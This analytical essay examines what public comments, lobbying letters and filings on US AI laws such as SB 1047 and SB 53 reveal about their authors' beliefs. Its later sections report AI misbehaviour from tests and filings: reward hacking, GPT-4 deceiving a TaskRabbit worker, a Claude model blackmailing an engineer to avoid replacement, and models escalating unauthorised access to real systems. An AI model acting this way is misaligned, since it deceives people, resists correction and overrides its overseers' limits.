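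Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely, grouping the writers differently. The sample included 16 letters from Big Tech, five from Small Tech, four from venture capital, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and eleven from universities, advocacy groups, think tanks and professional bodies. Here the associations count as industry. One of them, Chamber of Progress, whose letter against SB 1047 the previous section coded, counts as civil society in the totals. Carvão and colleagues base their finding that civil society stresses equity, accountability and redress mostly on some of the last eleven letters. The finding may well be right about the groups that wrote them, but the 9,318 comments add little support for it.

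Their finding that technology companies disagree with each other is more secure, because a reader can check it against a couple of dozen letters. IBM and Microsoft emphasised trust and documentation. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed, and venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Anthropic was unusual in asking the government to require tests for national security risks. A researcher who coded all of these as one "industry" group would miss these differences.

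The rules for labelling worldviews can also misclassify or exclude comments. The researchers told the model to label a comment "national security hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. But the government had asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so a company could get that label just by answering in the same terms. None of the six worldviews suits a person who wants AI development to stop. Gemini found no valid second label for 463 comments, many of which described AI as theft, and one of the discarded comments called it "a huckster scam". Losing these comments makes the data less useful for studying disagreement about risk.

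To test the labelling, the team compared Gemini's labels with GPT-4 Turbo's. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution and about 85% on worldview. Because 97% of the comments fall into one institution category, chance alone would give about 95% agreement on type. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.8, which is still good. The 85% is harder to interpret because both models could make the same mistake, the team refined its instructions after the comparison, and it gives no accuracy figure against human labels.

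### Who cites what

Tran and colleagues asked the narrower question of what sources commenters cite to federal agencies. They drew on 40 dockets from ten agencies, but a regression on the final 2,664 comments lists only 26 dockets, so filtering apparently removed every comment from the other 14. The team used a language model to find citations and sorted 26,540 of them by type. Over half were to websites, a category that includes technical reports, company blogs and news stories.

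Tran and colleagues estimate that comments twice as long contain about 2.4 times as many citations. They therefore used a statistical model to compare groups at equal length, adjusting for the docket and for organisations that commented several times. The table gives each group's citation rate relative to businesses, whose rate is set at 1.

| Group | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
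|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

*Not reliably different from businesses.

The model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length and nine or ten in a university comment of the same length. The margins of error for universities and civil society do not come close to 1. Because the model compares comments of equal length, a company that writes much more can still give an agency more sources in total. The figure for individuals covers only those who wrote at least two pages.

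The gap may also depend partly on who signs the comments. Trade associations cite legal sources over three times as often as individual businesses do, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies send informal comments while their associations supply the legal sources. If that is right, businesses have access to more evidence than their own letters contain. Under their rules, Carvão and colleagues would have counted the associations' citations as civil society's.

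Among citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society, but the differences between groups disappeared once the team allowed for variation between individual organisations. AI researchers routinely publish this way, so citing a preprint doesn't imply that a commenter lacked better evidence. But officials who read the comments often have to judge a study before any journal's reviewers have.

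More than half of 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). This group consists of 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Among citations to research papers, 40.3% of universities' citations were to their own work, against 15.6% for businesses, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses stand out only in their use of preprints, which made up 64% of their citations to their own research.

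Self-citation often has an innocent explanation. A developer may be the only organisation that has run a given test on its own model, and a university lab may have written much of the literature on a narrow topic. But officials may then be relying on a result that nobody outside the organisation has checked.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using a scheme by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow a decision-maker's choices towards a favoured policy, while an honest broker uses it to widen or clarify those choices. A science arbiter answers factual questions. The team describes civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of sources, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite fewer and rely more on their own standing. Universities and government bodies come closer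 to science arbiters, since they mostly cite the kind of material they produce.

Pielke's types are hard to apply to these comments because they depend on what commenters do with the policy options, which Tran and colleagues did not record. Suppose a campaign group wants a ban on large training runs and cites 30 papers, all about danger. A startup cites nothing, but sets out three ways to write an exemption and what each would cost. The campaign group looks like the honest broker if we judge by citation count, even though it offered one option and the startup offered three.

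Tran and colleagues acknowledge most of the problem. They did not examine the context of citations, so a paper counts the same whether a commenter attacks it or relies on it. They also write that civil society groups appear to draw on "whatever sources support their position", which fairly describes issue advocates. And citation counts miss evidence that has no outside source, such as a company's own figures on how long its safety tests take. In a survey the team cites, former Environmental Protection Agency officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a company can provide without citing anything.

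The citation gap still means that a reader checking a claim about AI is more likely to find an outside source in a university's letter than in a business's. To identify honest brokers, someone would have to read a sample of comments and record how many options each one presents and whether it gives evidence against the one it recommends.

### How the same groups argue about everything else

A trade association that complains about the cost of an AI law may be expressing a view about AI, or it may be making the same complaint trade associations make about any regulation. DOCKET provides a baseline because it covers federal rules of all kinds. Spangher and colleagues had a language model label the main concern behind each claim. Industry's claims were 63% economic, and law firms' were 67% legal. Among unions' claims, 39% were about safety and 30% about economics. Individuals had the widest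 spread of concerns, with 35% of their claims about the environment, 20% about public health and 12% about fairness and rights.

"Safety" here means accidents and dangers to workers, so the unions' 39% does not measure worry about AI. Their share also varied widely between agencies. Only 2% of industry's claims were about safety, which suggests that a business letter on an AI bill will probably be about costs whether or not its author thinks the models are dangerous. A developer that writes mostly about dangers departs from this pattern, so its choice of subject is more informative.

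Some of these differences arise because groups comment on different rules. Spangher and colleagues therefore looked at 292 dockets in which at least two groups had made five or more claims each. Their measure of difference is 0 when two groups divide their claims among the concerns in the same way. It averaged 0.18 within a docket, compared with 0.42 across dockets. Groups seem to argue differently even about the same rule, though some of the 0.18 could be chance because some groups may have made as few as five claims.

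The two teams reach nearly opposite conclusions about "information capture", the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory that well-resourced companies gain influence by flooding regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues find little support for it in comments alone, because businesses cite less than most other organisations. Spangher and colleagues regard it as confirmed, because industry and law firms concentrate on the economic and legal arguments that agencies have to answer. Neither result is conclusive, because businesses could still submit large amounts of technical detail without citations, and companies would write about costs, and their lawyers about law, even if officials paid those arguments no special attention. Showing capture would require evidence that the material changed the rules at the expense of the public or other groups.

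### Why commenters are not a sample of the public

The people who commented on the Action Plan chose to do so, so their comments are not a representative sample of American opinion, although Carvão and colleagues call them "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". IFP found that about 95% of the individual comments were about copyright. That could happen even if copyright were the main AI worry of only 2% of American adults, provided each of them was a thousand times as likely to comment as anyone else. Only about one in 600 of these worried adults would need to comment to produce that many. The same comments could also come from a country where half the adults have this worry, so we can learn almost nothing from the 95% about how common it is.

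More comments would not give a reliable measure of public opinion. Pollsters can get a usable estimate from a random sample of 1,000 adults but not from 10,000 volunteers, because nobody knows how much more likely some kinds of people were to volunteer than others. Pollsters can partly correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they need to know who answered, and 40% of the individuals who wrote to the White House were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

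The way a government asks also affects who answers. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three national consultations on AI:

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | models with open weights | safe and responsible AI | roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
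| Submissions | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
| Largest group | individuals, 74% | individuals, 36% | academics, 58% |

The Colombian ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call for comments. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline. American officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia allowed two months for comments and held roundtables and an online town hall. Its consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments based on automated calculations. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

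They conclude that people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. That description is reasonable for Colombia, where over half the respondents were academics, but less convincing for the United States, where 241 of the 326 submissions came from individuals. A third of these were anonymous, and some gave only a job, such as "artist" or "systems engineer". They may have had a stake in open models without being insiders. The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because Colombia's form recorded professional backgrounds. A professor who wrote as a private citizen would probably count as an academic in Colombia and as an individual in the United States.

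The number of comments can change enormously between two requests from the same office. When NITRD later asked for ideas on a federal plan for AI research, it published 333 responses, about a thirtieth as many as for the Action Plan. It had promised to consider the earlier comments again, so people who had already commented had less reason to write. The subject may also have attracted fewer artists. Given these differences, the drop is not evidence that Americans had lost interest in AI.

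Organisations also choose whether to comment. Writing a detailed letter takes staff time, so companies and groups with policy departments write more of them, and they answer the requests for comment that matter most to their business or cause. A company that doesn't write may be indifferent or content with the proposal, or it may have relied on its trade association or made its case in a private meeting. So the printed list of SB 1047's supporters and opponents cannot show how opinion divided among the organisations that stayed silent.

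## How far does a submission show what its author believes?

A letter is evidence of its author's belief only to the extent that the author would have been less likely to write it without that belief. If a trade association would warn of high costs whatever its staff thought, even a strongly worded warning is almost no evidence of what they think.

### How much should one letter change a reader's mind?

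Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can put numbers on this. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that an association believes a bill would ruin its members. The association would send a warning of ruin with probability 0.9 if it believed this, and with probability 0.7 if it didn't. It sends the warning:

P(belief | warning) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

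The reader has learned very little from the association's warning. Suppose instead that a developer writes that a bill's burden is bearable. It would write this with probability 0.5 if it believed it, but only 0.1 if it didn't, because a false admission would weaken its case for changing the bill. Starting from 50%, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%, that the developer believes its statement. How far the reader's estimate should move depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 5 for the developer's admission and about 1.3 for the association's warning.

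Silence is evidence too, as the last column shows:

| Statement | Probability if the author believes it | Probability if not | Chance of belief after the statement | Chance of belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association warns of ruin | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| Developer admits the burden is bearable | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 36% |

If the association sends no warning, the reader's estimate halves, a much bigger change than the warning would have caused. But silence is informative only if the author would have spoken up about a real concern. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers. Perhaps the companies had no objection, or perhaps they disliked the protections but kept quiet because they thought complaining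 would look bad.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but there is some evidence about which kinds of statement are routine. The DOCKET data showed that industry's claims about federal rules are mostly economic, so a cost warning from a trade association is close to what anyone would expect. Admissions are less common. In August 2024 Anthropic told Governor Newsom that SB 1047 "presents a feasible compliance burden", which resembles the developer's admission in the example. But 0.1 may be too low for Anthropic, which had obtained some of the amendments it asked for, has a reputation for caution to protect, and could gain from a law that was harder on its competitors. If the figure were 0.3, the estimate would rise only to about 63%.

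### The same organisations in a text and a questionnaire

The best test would compare what organisations write with what they privately think. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) offers a partial test by comparing two statements from the same respondents. It uses 857 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI, dated between February 2020 and April 2021. In 348 of these, respondents both wrote free text and answered survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can find out why an AI system produced a result).

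The researchers had a language model, Qwen3.5, score every text five times on the same three concerns, using a scale from 0 to 5. The scores barely changed between runs, with repeatability above 0.99 for all three concerns (1 means identical scores).

The scores were barely correlated with the survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly. Knowing how much an organisation's text focused on safety would hardly have helped anyone guess how worried it said it was in the survey.

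Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then put the text and survey scores on a common scale, averaged the three concerns and subtracted the survey average from the text average. The 38 business associations scored +1.00, so they stressed the concerns more in their texts than in their survey answers. The 15 public authorities scored −0.70. Academics, NGOs, trade unions and individual EU citizens also had negative averages, but their margins of error included zero.

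The researchers can't tell from their data whether trade associations exaggerate their worries in public, perhaps to look responsible. They consider such motives plausible, but the conventions of position papers, differences in expertise or different readings of the task could also explain their findings.

The model and the survey also measured different things. The model rated whether a text discussed safety risks, accidents or reliability, while respondents rated their own concern. If an association spent three pages arguing that existing product-safety law already covers AI, the model could give the text a high safety score while the association truthfully reported low concern. The problem remained when the researchers gave the model examples and told it to predict the survey answers instead, with correlations of only 0.05 to 0.16.

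Each score is relative to the sample average, so the +1.00 doesn't necessarily mean that business associations wrote about risk more than other respondents did. They could have written about it as much as everyone else and ticked lower numbers in the survey. Respondents sent both the survey and their written comments to the Commission, which publishes contributions, so they had reasons to manage their image in both. The survey answers do not seem random, since respondents who reported strong concern about safety also tended to report more support for explainability, even where text and survey diverged most.

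How often a group mentions bioweapons or cyberattacks in its letters on SB 1047 therefore shows how much it emphasized those risks. A researcher needs other evidence to find out how worried the group was.

### Safety frameworks and dissenting staff

Developers also describe dangers in their published safety and security protocols, often called safety frameworks. In a press release, Senator Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had voluntarily committed to testing their models and adopting safety protocols, and presented SB 53 as a way to write those commitments into law.

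A company with a detailed plan for keeping its models from helping to make bioweapons would have trouble telling lawmakers that the danger is imaginary. But it can consistently have a plan and oppose a law that requires one. It may want to revise the plan without a regulator's oversight, or fear lawsuits, or prefer a federal law. In August 2024 former OpenAI employees complained that the company was fighting requirements it mostly claimed to follow already. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, made a similar charge against AI companies generally, that they said they wanted regulation but opposed it when lawmakers tried to regulate them. If the charge is right, it casts doubt on what the companies said about wanting regulation, but it isn't evidence that they thought AI was safe.

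A framework is also a public document that a company could write for show. Spending on the tests is better evidence of belief, though a company might pay for them to reassure customers or to prevent a stricter law. No rule against false statements like the one in SB 53 applied to the letters of 2024. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

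Employees sometimes contradict their employers. In September 2024, around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported SB 1047 in a public statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation.

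A current OpenAI employee who signed was publicly disagreeing with their employer and probably had little to gain from it. Few people would do that without believing what they signed. The other signatures vary in how much they show, because former employees risked less and Anthropic's staff worked for a company that had already judged the bill good on balance. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, had moved to Anthropic by the time he signed. Another signatory, Rob Keele, was head of legal at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, also backed the bill.

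The statement shows that "OpenAI's view" of the bill was the position its leaders had chosen, and that some people who knew the technology well were more worried than the company's opposition might suggest. It can't show what most staff thought. The four companies employed many thousands of people, and those who agreed with the statement had good reasons to keep quiet, while those who disagreed had no need to write anything.

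### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. Under US securities law, investors can sue if the document contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lobbying letters carry no comparable liability, so readers can compare Anthropic's letters with the filing to check whether it tells lawmakers and investors different things.

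A submission mostly doesn't show what its author believes about danger. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing are about risks. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company acknowledges this concern within its own organisation. Anthropic also tells investors that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. It warns that even the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

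Anthropic also lists risks in its IPO filing, which counts against the idea that it saves its warnings for politicians. The filing is weaker evidence that the company's leaders believe those warnings, because a company may lose a lawsuit for omitting a serious risk but seldom gets into trouble for listing a remote one. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter notes that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

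Even so, Anthropic's list is unusual. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's when it went public, and called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". But Anthropic also had more earlier public statements that its filing needed to match. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A month before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that if the company played the danger down, public statements by its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, would contradict it. So careful lawyers might have insisted on the warning whatever the executives thought.

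Warnings about AI may also have a commercial motive. In Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing them as frighteningly powerful. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) reply that *Anthropic's Pro-Regulation Message Is Good Marketing Because It's Sincere*. They may well be right, but if warnings are good marketing, a company that didn't believe them would also have a reason to issue them, so we can't tell from the warnings alone whether a company believes them.

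Some readers thought Anthropic's S-1 understates what the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound normal. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to everyone else. Risk factors are supposed to cover whatever might cost shareholders money, so harm to other people belongs there mainly because it could damage the business, and the number of pages is a poor measure of how worried anyone is.

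Specific admissions are more informative than statements about risks to humanity, because a court could check the admissions against the company's logs but has no way to check the broader statements. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

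### Did opponents copy Andreessen Horowitz?

Copying reduces the value of additional letters as evidence. Suppose five associations have seen the same figures, so either all five believe a bill would be ruinous or none does, and each would send a warning with the probabilities used earlier. Five warnings sent independently would raise the estimated probability that the associations believe this from 50% to 78%. If one association writes the letter and the other four sign whatever it sends, the estimate rises only to 56%, the same as after a single warning.

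The maker of a documentary about SB 1047 has alleged that opponents' arguments appear to have passed from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, then to members of Congress, and then to Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

The later steps are documented. Li published an article against the bill in Fortune on 6 August 2024. Three days later the California Chamber of Commerce cited it in an article (CalChamber, 2024), alongside its own objections about open-source development and a "kill switch". On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom against the bill. Pelosi then issued a statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, mentioning a letter to Newsom and referring readers to Li and her article. Later, a group of organisations cited the eight members in R Street Institute's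 *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

The evidence that Andreessen Horowitz influenced Li is much weaker. The firm was a lead investor in a startup that Li had founded, and it was campaigning against the bill well before her article appeared. Wiener complained on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), about letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website from the firm and from Y Combinator, which funds startups. The investment and the timing fit the allegation, but they would be the same if Li had reached her own conclusions.

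By mid-July, Fortune (2024) counted Li among the bill's critics, along with the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. That was before her article but after the firm's campaign began, so it doesn't rule out the firm's influence. There is better evidence against a single source, because one of the opponents' main arguments predates the firm's campaign. In March 2024, Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress complained that the bill regulated developers instead of problematic users. The R Street coalition's central objection was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". People who read the same bill with similar interests will often come up with similar objections.

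The members of Congress also seem to have followed the bill themselves. In a letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the California Assembly, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they acknowledged that recent amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but said the bill's underlying construct still had substantial problems. Somebody only passing on talking points would have had less reason to acknowledge these improvements.

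Supporters answered quickly. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the letter to Newsom and Pelosi's statement made many of the same points. Gandhi also accused the members of obstructing a state law while Congress was in gridlock over a federal one. *Lies and deception*, which Lovely wrote with another journalist, went further and accused the bill's opponents of spreading lies and half-truths for profit, though it named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who had argued in good faith.

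Andreessen Horowitz and its partner Martin Casado didn't respond to the journalists' request for comment. In a letter replying to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his intentions laudable but argued that the bill would fail to achieve its goals, hinder innovation and investment, and weaken American leadership in technology. The letter predates Li's article by four days, so it doesn't address the allegation about her. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that Casado said after the veto that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.

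Proof that people drew on each other's statements would not show whether they believed what they said. Pelosi may have been convinced by Li's article, or she may have already opposed the bill and wanted an expert to cite, and her statement would read the same either way.

Supporters also repeated one another, mostly openly. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post thanking supporters, over 7,000 people signed a petition for the bill and over 4,000 called the governor's office in September 2024. Among opponents, 228 people, many of them academics and startup founders, signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. A signature is some evidence that the person agreed with the general position, but very little evidence that they had thought about any particular sentence.

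### Interests the letters left out

A financial interest makes it more likely that an author would have written the same letter without believing it, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is correct. Critics of Li complained that neither her Fortune article nor the statements from Congress mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's stake in her startup. Readers would have found this useful to know, particularly as Pelosi presented her as an academic authority.

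The open letter against the bill has a similar gap. It lists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of its first three signatories, only as professors at UC Berkeley. Both also co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software and has released an open-weight model. The documentary-maker also pointed out that a daughter of Representative Zoe Lofgren worked on Google's legal team and that Pelosi had long held a position in the chipmaker Nvidia. Members of Congress have to disclose their shareholdings, so Pelosi's interest was public, but her statement didn't mention it. None of this is evidence that either politician acted because of these ties.

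Supporters had interests too. Musk's xAI competes with OpenAI and Google, which opposed the bill, although xAI would also have had to comply with it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, apparently in part because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work. Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote that some of the actors who campaigned for it dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. If he is right, support for the bill did not always reflect a belief in catastrophic risk.

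Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and helped shape the bill, advised xAI and held shares in another AI company. When opponents called the shares a conflict of interest, he gave them up, which one supporter estimated cost him about $20 million. That removed one reason he might have had for backing the bill without believing in the danger, and few people would give up so much money over a danger they thought was imaginary.

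## Which dangers did each group describe in the United States?

Supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53 mostly wrote about weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Opponents mostly wrote about dangers that the laws might create, especially less competition in the AI market and an American industry that loses ground to China. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, treated chemical and biological weapons as a real danger, and one of the bill's sponsors wanted to help startups compete with the largest companies.

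### How a model could lead to a disaster

Most letters name a danger without explaining how it would happen. Legislative staff gave the fullest explanations. In their July 2025 analysis of SB 53, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared what a criminal could do with and without a frontier model.

Staff imagined someone without expert training trying to make a biological weapon. A search engine might lead this person to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could also pull that information together and guide the person through making a new pathogen. Staff also noted that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a model could write the malicious code and find the weak points in the target's systems by itself. SB 1047 covered a biological attack only if it caused mass casualties, and a cyberattack only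 if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. SB 53 set its own minimums.

In a loss of control, the model itself causes the harm. Developers train many models by rewarding them for reaching a goal, and a model may reach it in a way nobody intended. Staff gave the example of a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had used in his research. The system learned to circle in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. Staff also described tests in which models deceived or threatened people. GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision, to get help with a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In an experiment, a Claude model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the engineer.

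Staff wrote less about how a model that misbehaves in a test would later kill people. They expected such behaviour to become dangerous as AI takes on critical jobs, and acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the extent of the risk. In an open letter, current and former OpenAI employees warned of a much larger harm than either bill required, a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the letter at the top of its 2024 analysis of SB 1047.

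New York's RAISE Act was based on similar threat models. The California staff compared it with SB 53 in 2025, before Governor Hochul had decided whether to sign it, and found that the two bills defined risks and critical incidents similarly. These definitions are evidence of what worried New York's lawmakers, but not of which dangers RAISE's supporters and opponents described.

### Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google

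On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it took two kinds of catastrophe very seriously. In one, people misuse AI on a large scale, for example to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. In the other, AI systems "act autonomously in destructive ways". Anthropic thought most existing systems could not yet do such harm but future ones probably would.

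Anthropic also argued in the letter that a developer should share the blame if its carelessness contributes to somebody else's attack. A developer can train a model to refuse to help, whereas a laptop manufacturer could not realistically prevent a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack. Anthropic therefore argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

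In Amodei's letter to Governor Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called catastrophic risks the most serious that AI raises and the ones the market was least likely to handle well. It named cyberattacks and biology as the main areas of concern. Anthropic agreed that such risks might in theory be a matter for the federal government, but it did not expect Congress to act in time.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks matter for national security, and he did not call them exaggerated. He wanted federal agencies to handle them because states would otherwise compete with those agencies for the few available experts. The letter doesn't mention cyberattacks or loss of control, but it names deepfakes and bias in hiring as problems that states could address.

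OpenAI also warned that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, which would make it harder for the United States to keep its lead over "countries like China" and to promote democratic values. Kwon did not explain what China would do with a lead in AI or how much damage would follow.

Meta's objections were narrower. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said he shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely. Sherman complained that benchmarks for the bill's safety tests did not exist. This complaint doesn't deny the danger, since a danger can be real even if nobody has a good test for it. He also warned that the bill would discourage an important way for startups and small businesses to compete.

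Google also wrote to lawmakers, according to The Markup. It described a specific threat in the model card, or technical description, that it published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the SB 53 analysis quotes. Google thought a later version might soon give significant help with major cyberattacks and cut the resources an attacker needs by a factor of ten or more. A company can therefore describe a specific danger in one document while its lobbyists concentrate on other subjects.

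### Trade associations on liability and small models

In June 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses. The passages that committee staff reprinted do not name any catastrophe. At the Assembly hearing on 2 July, according to the CalMatters transcript, the Chamber's Laura Bennett compared the bill to a rule requiring engine designers to certify that nobody could use their engine to build an unreasonably dangerous car. In her comparison, the person who misuses the engine causes the harm, and the designer can do little about it. Three weeks later Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion because it thought developers have much more influence over how a model behaves than manufacturers have over a laptop.

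The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) refers to AI's "potential risks" without naming one, but cites an estimate that generative AI will add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. The harm it describes is that small businesses would lose the open-source models that let them compete with larger companies. It also argues that open models can make AI safer because outsiders can find flaws and fix them quickly.

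A year later, staff reprinted much more of what the California Chamber said about danger. In a coalition letter on SB 53, the Chamber, TechNet and other technology associations complained that the bill covered large developers but left out smaller ones whose models might be just as dangerous. They named the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model, and warned of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

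The argument that smaller models can also be dangerous was useful to the coalition whether or not its members were worried, because Newsom had given it as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. The coalition quoted him at length. It also asked for safety plans to leave out cyber threats, blackmail and theft by deception, arguing that people can already use ordinary computers for ransomware attacks that cause deaths and large losses. The coalition wanted the law to cover only the marginal risk, which is the danger a frontier model adds beyond that of existing tools.

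The coalition also warned that if the bill's disclosure rules made developers publish details of how they protect their models, attackers could use those details to break in. Its letter compared this to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras and its guards' routines online.

Chamber of Progress dismissed fears of runaway models in March 2024. In its 2025 letter on SB 53, it expressed doubt instead, calling the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and many misuse scenarios "speculative or unrealistic". But it also warned that the bill might miss smaller models with "significant real-world risks", without saying what those risks were.

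### Competition and China as dangers

Investors and startup groups described two dangers that lawmakers could create. One was a more concentrated industry. They argued that because the bill makes the original developer liable for what others do with a model, large companies would stop releasing open-weight models. Startups that cannot afford to train their own would then have to buy access from a few suppliers or give up. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that speaks for startups, warned of "regulatory moats", barriers that protect established companies. It did not mention any catastrophic danger from AI or estimate how many startups would suffer.

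Andreessen Horowitz added legal costs to this argument, saying that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to write and check risk certificates, while a startup has to pay an outside firm. People around Y Combinator also commonly made the open-source side of the argument. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes Wiener's visit to a sceptical audience at Y Combinator's headquarters, and reports critics' fear that companies like Meta would stop releasing open-weight models. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener in August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both work on open models. They called safe development "a shared responsibility" and wanted the law to divide that responsibility proportionately. In a post introducing the letter, Mozilla listed Y Combinator founders among those who had raised concerns about open source and startups.

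Opponents feared that the proposed law would cause concentration, while people who wanted more regulation worried about concentration for other reasons. The SB 53 staff pointed out that a few companies already dominate frontier AI because the models are so expensive to develop. If hospitals and banks all rely on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. The owners of powerful systems might also use them to suppress dissent or spread propaganda.

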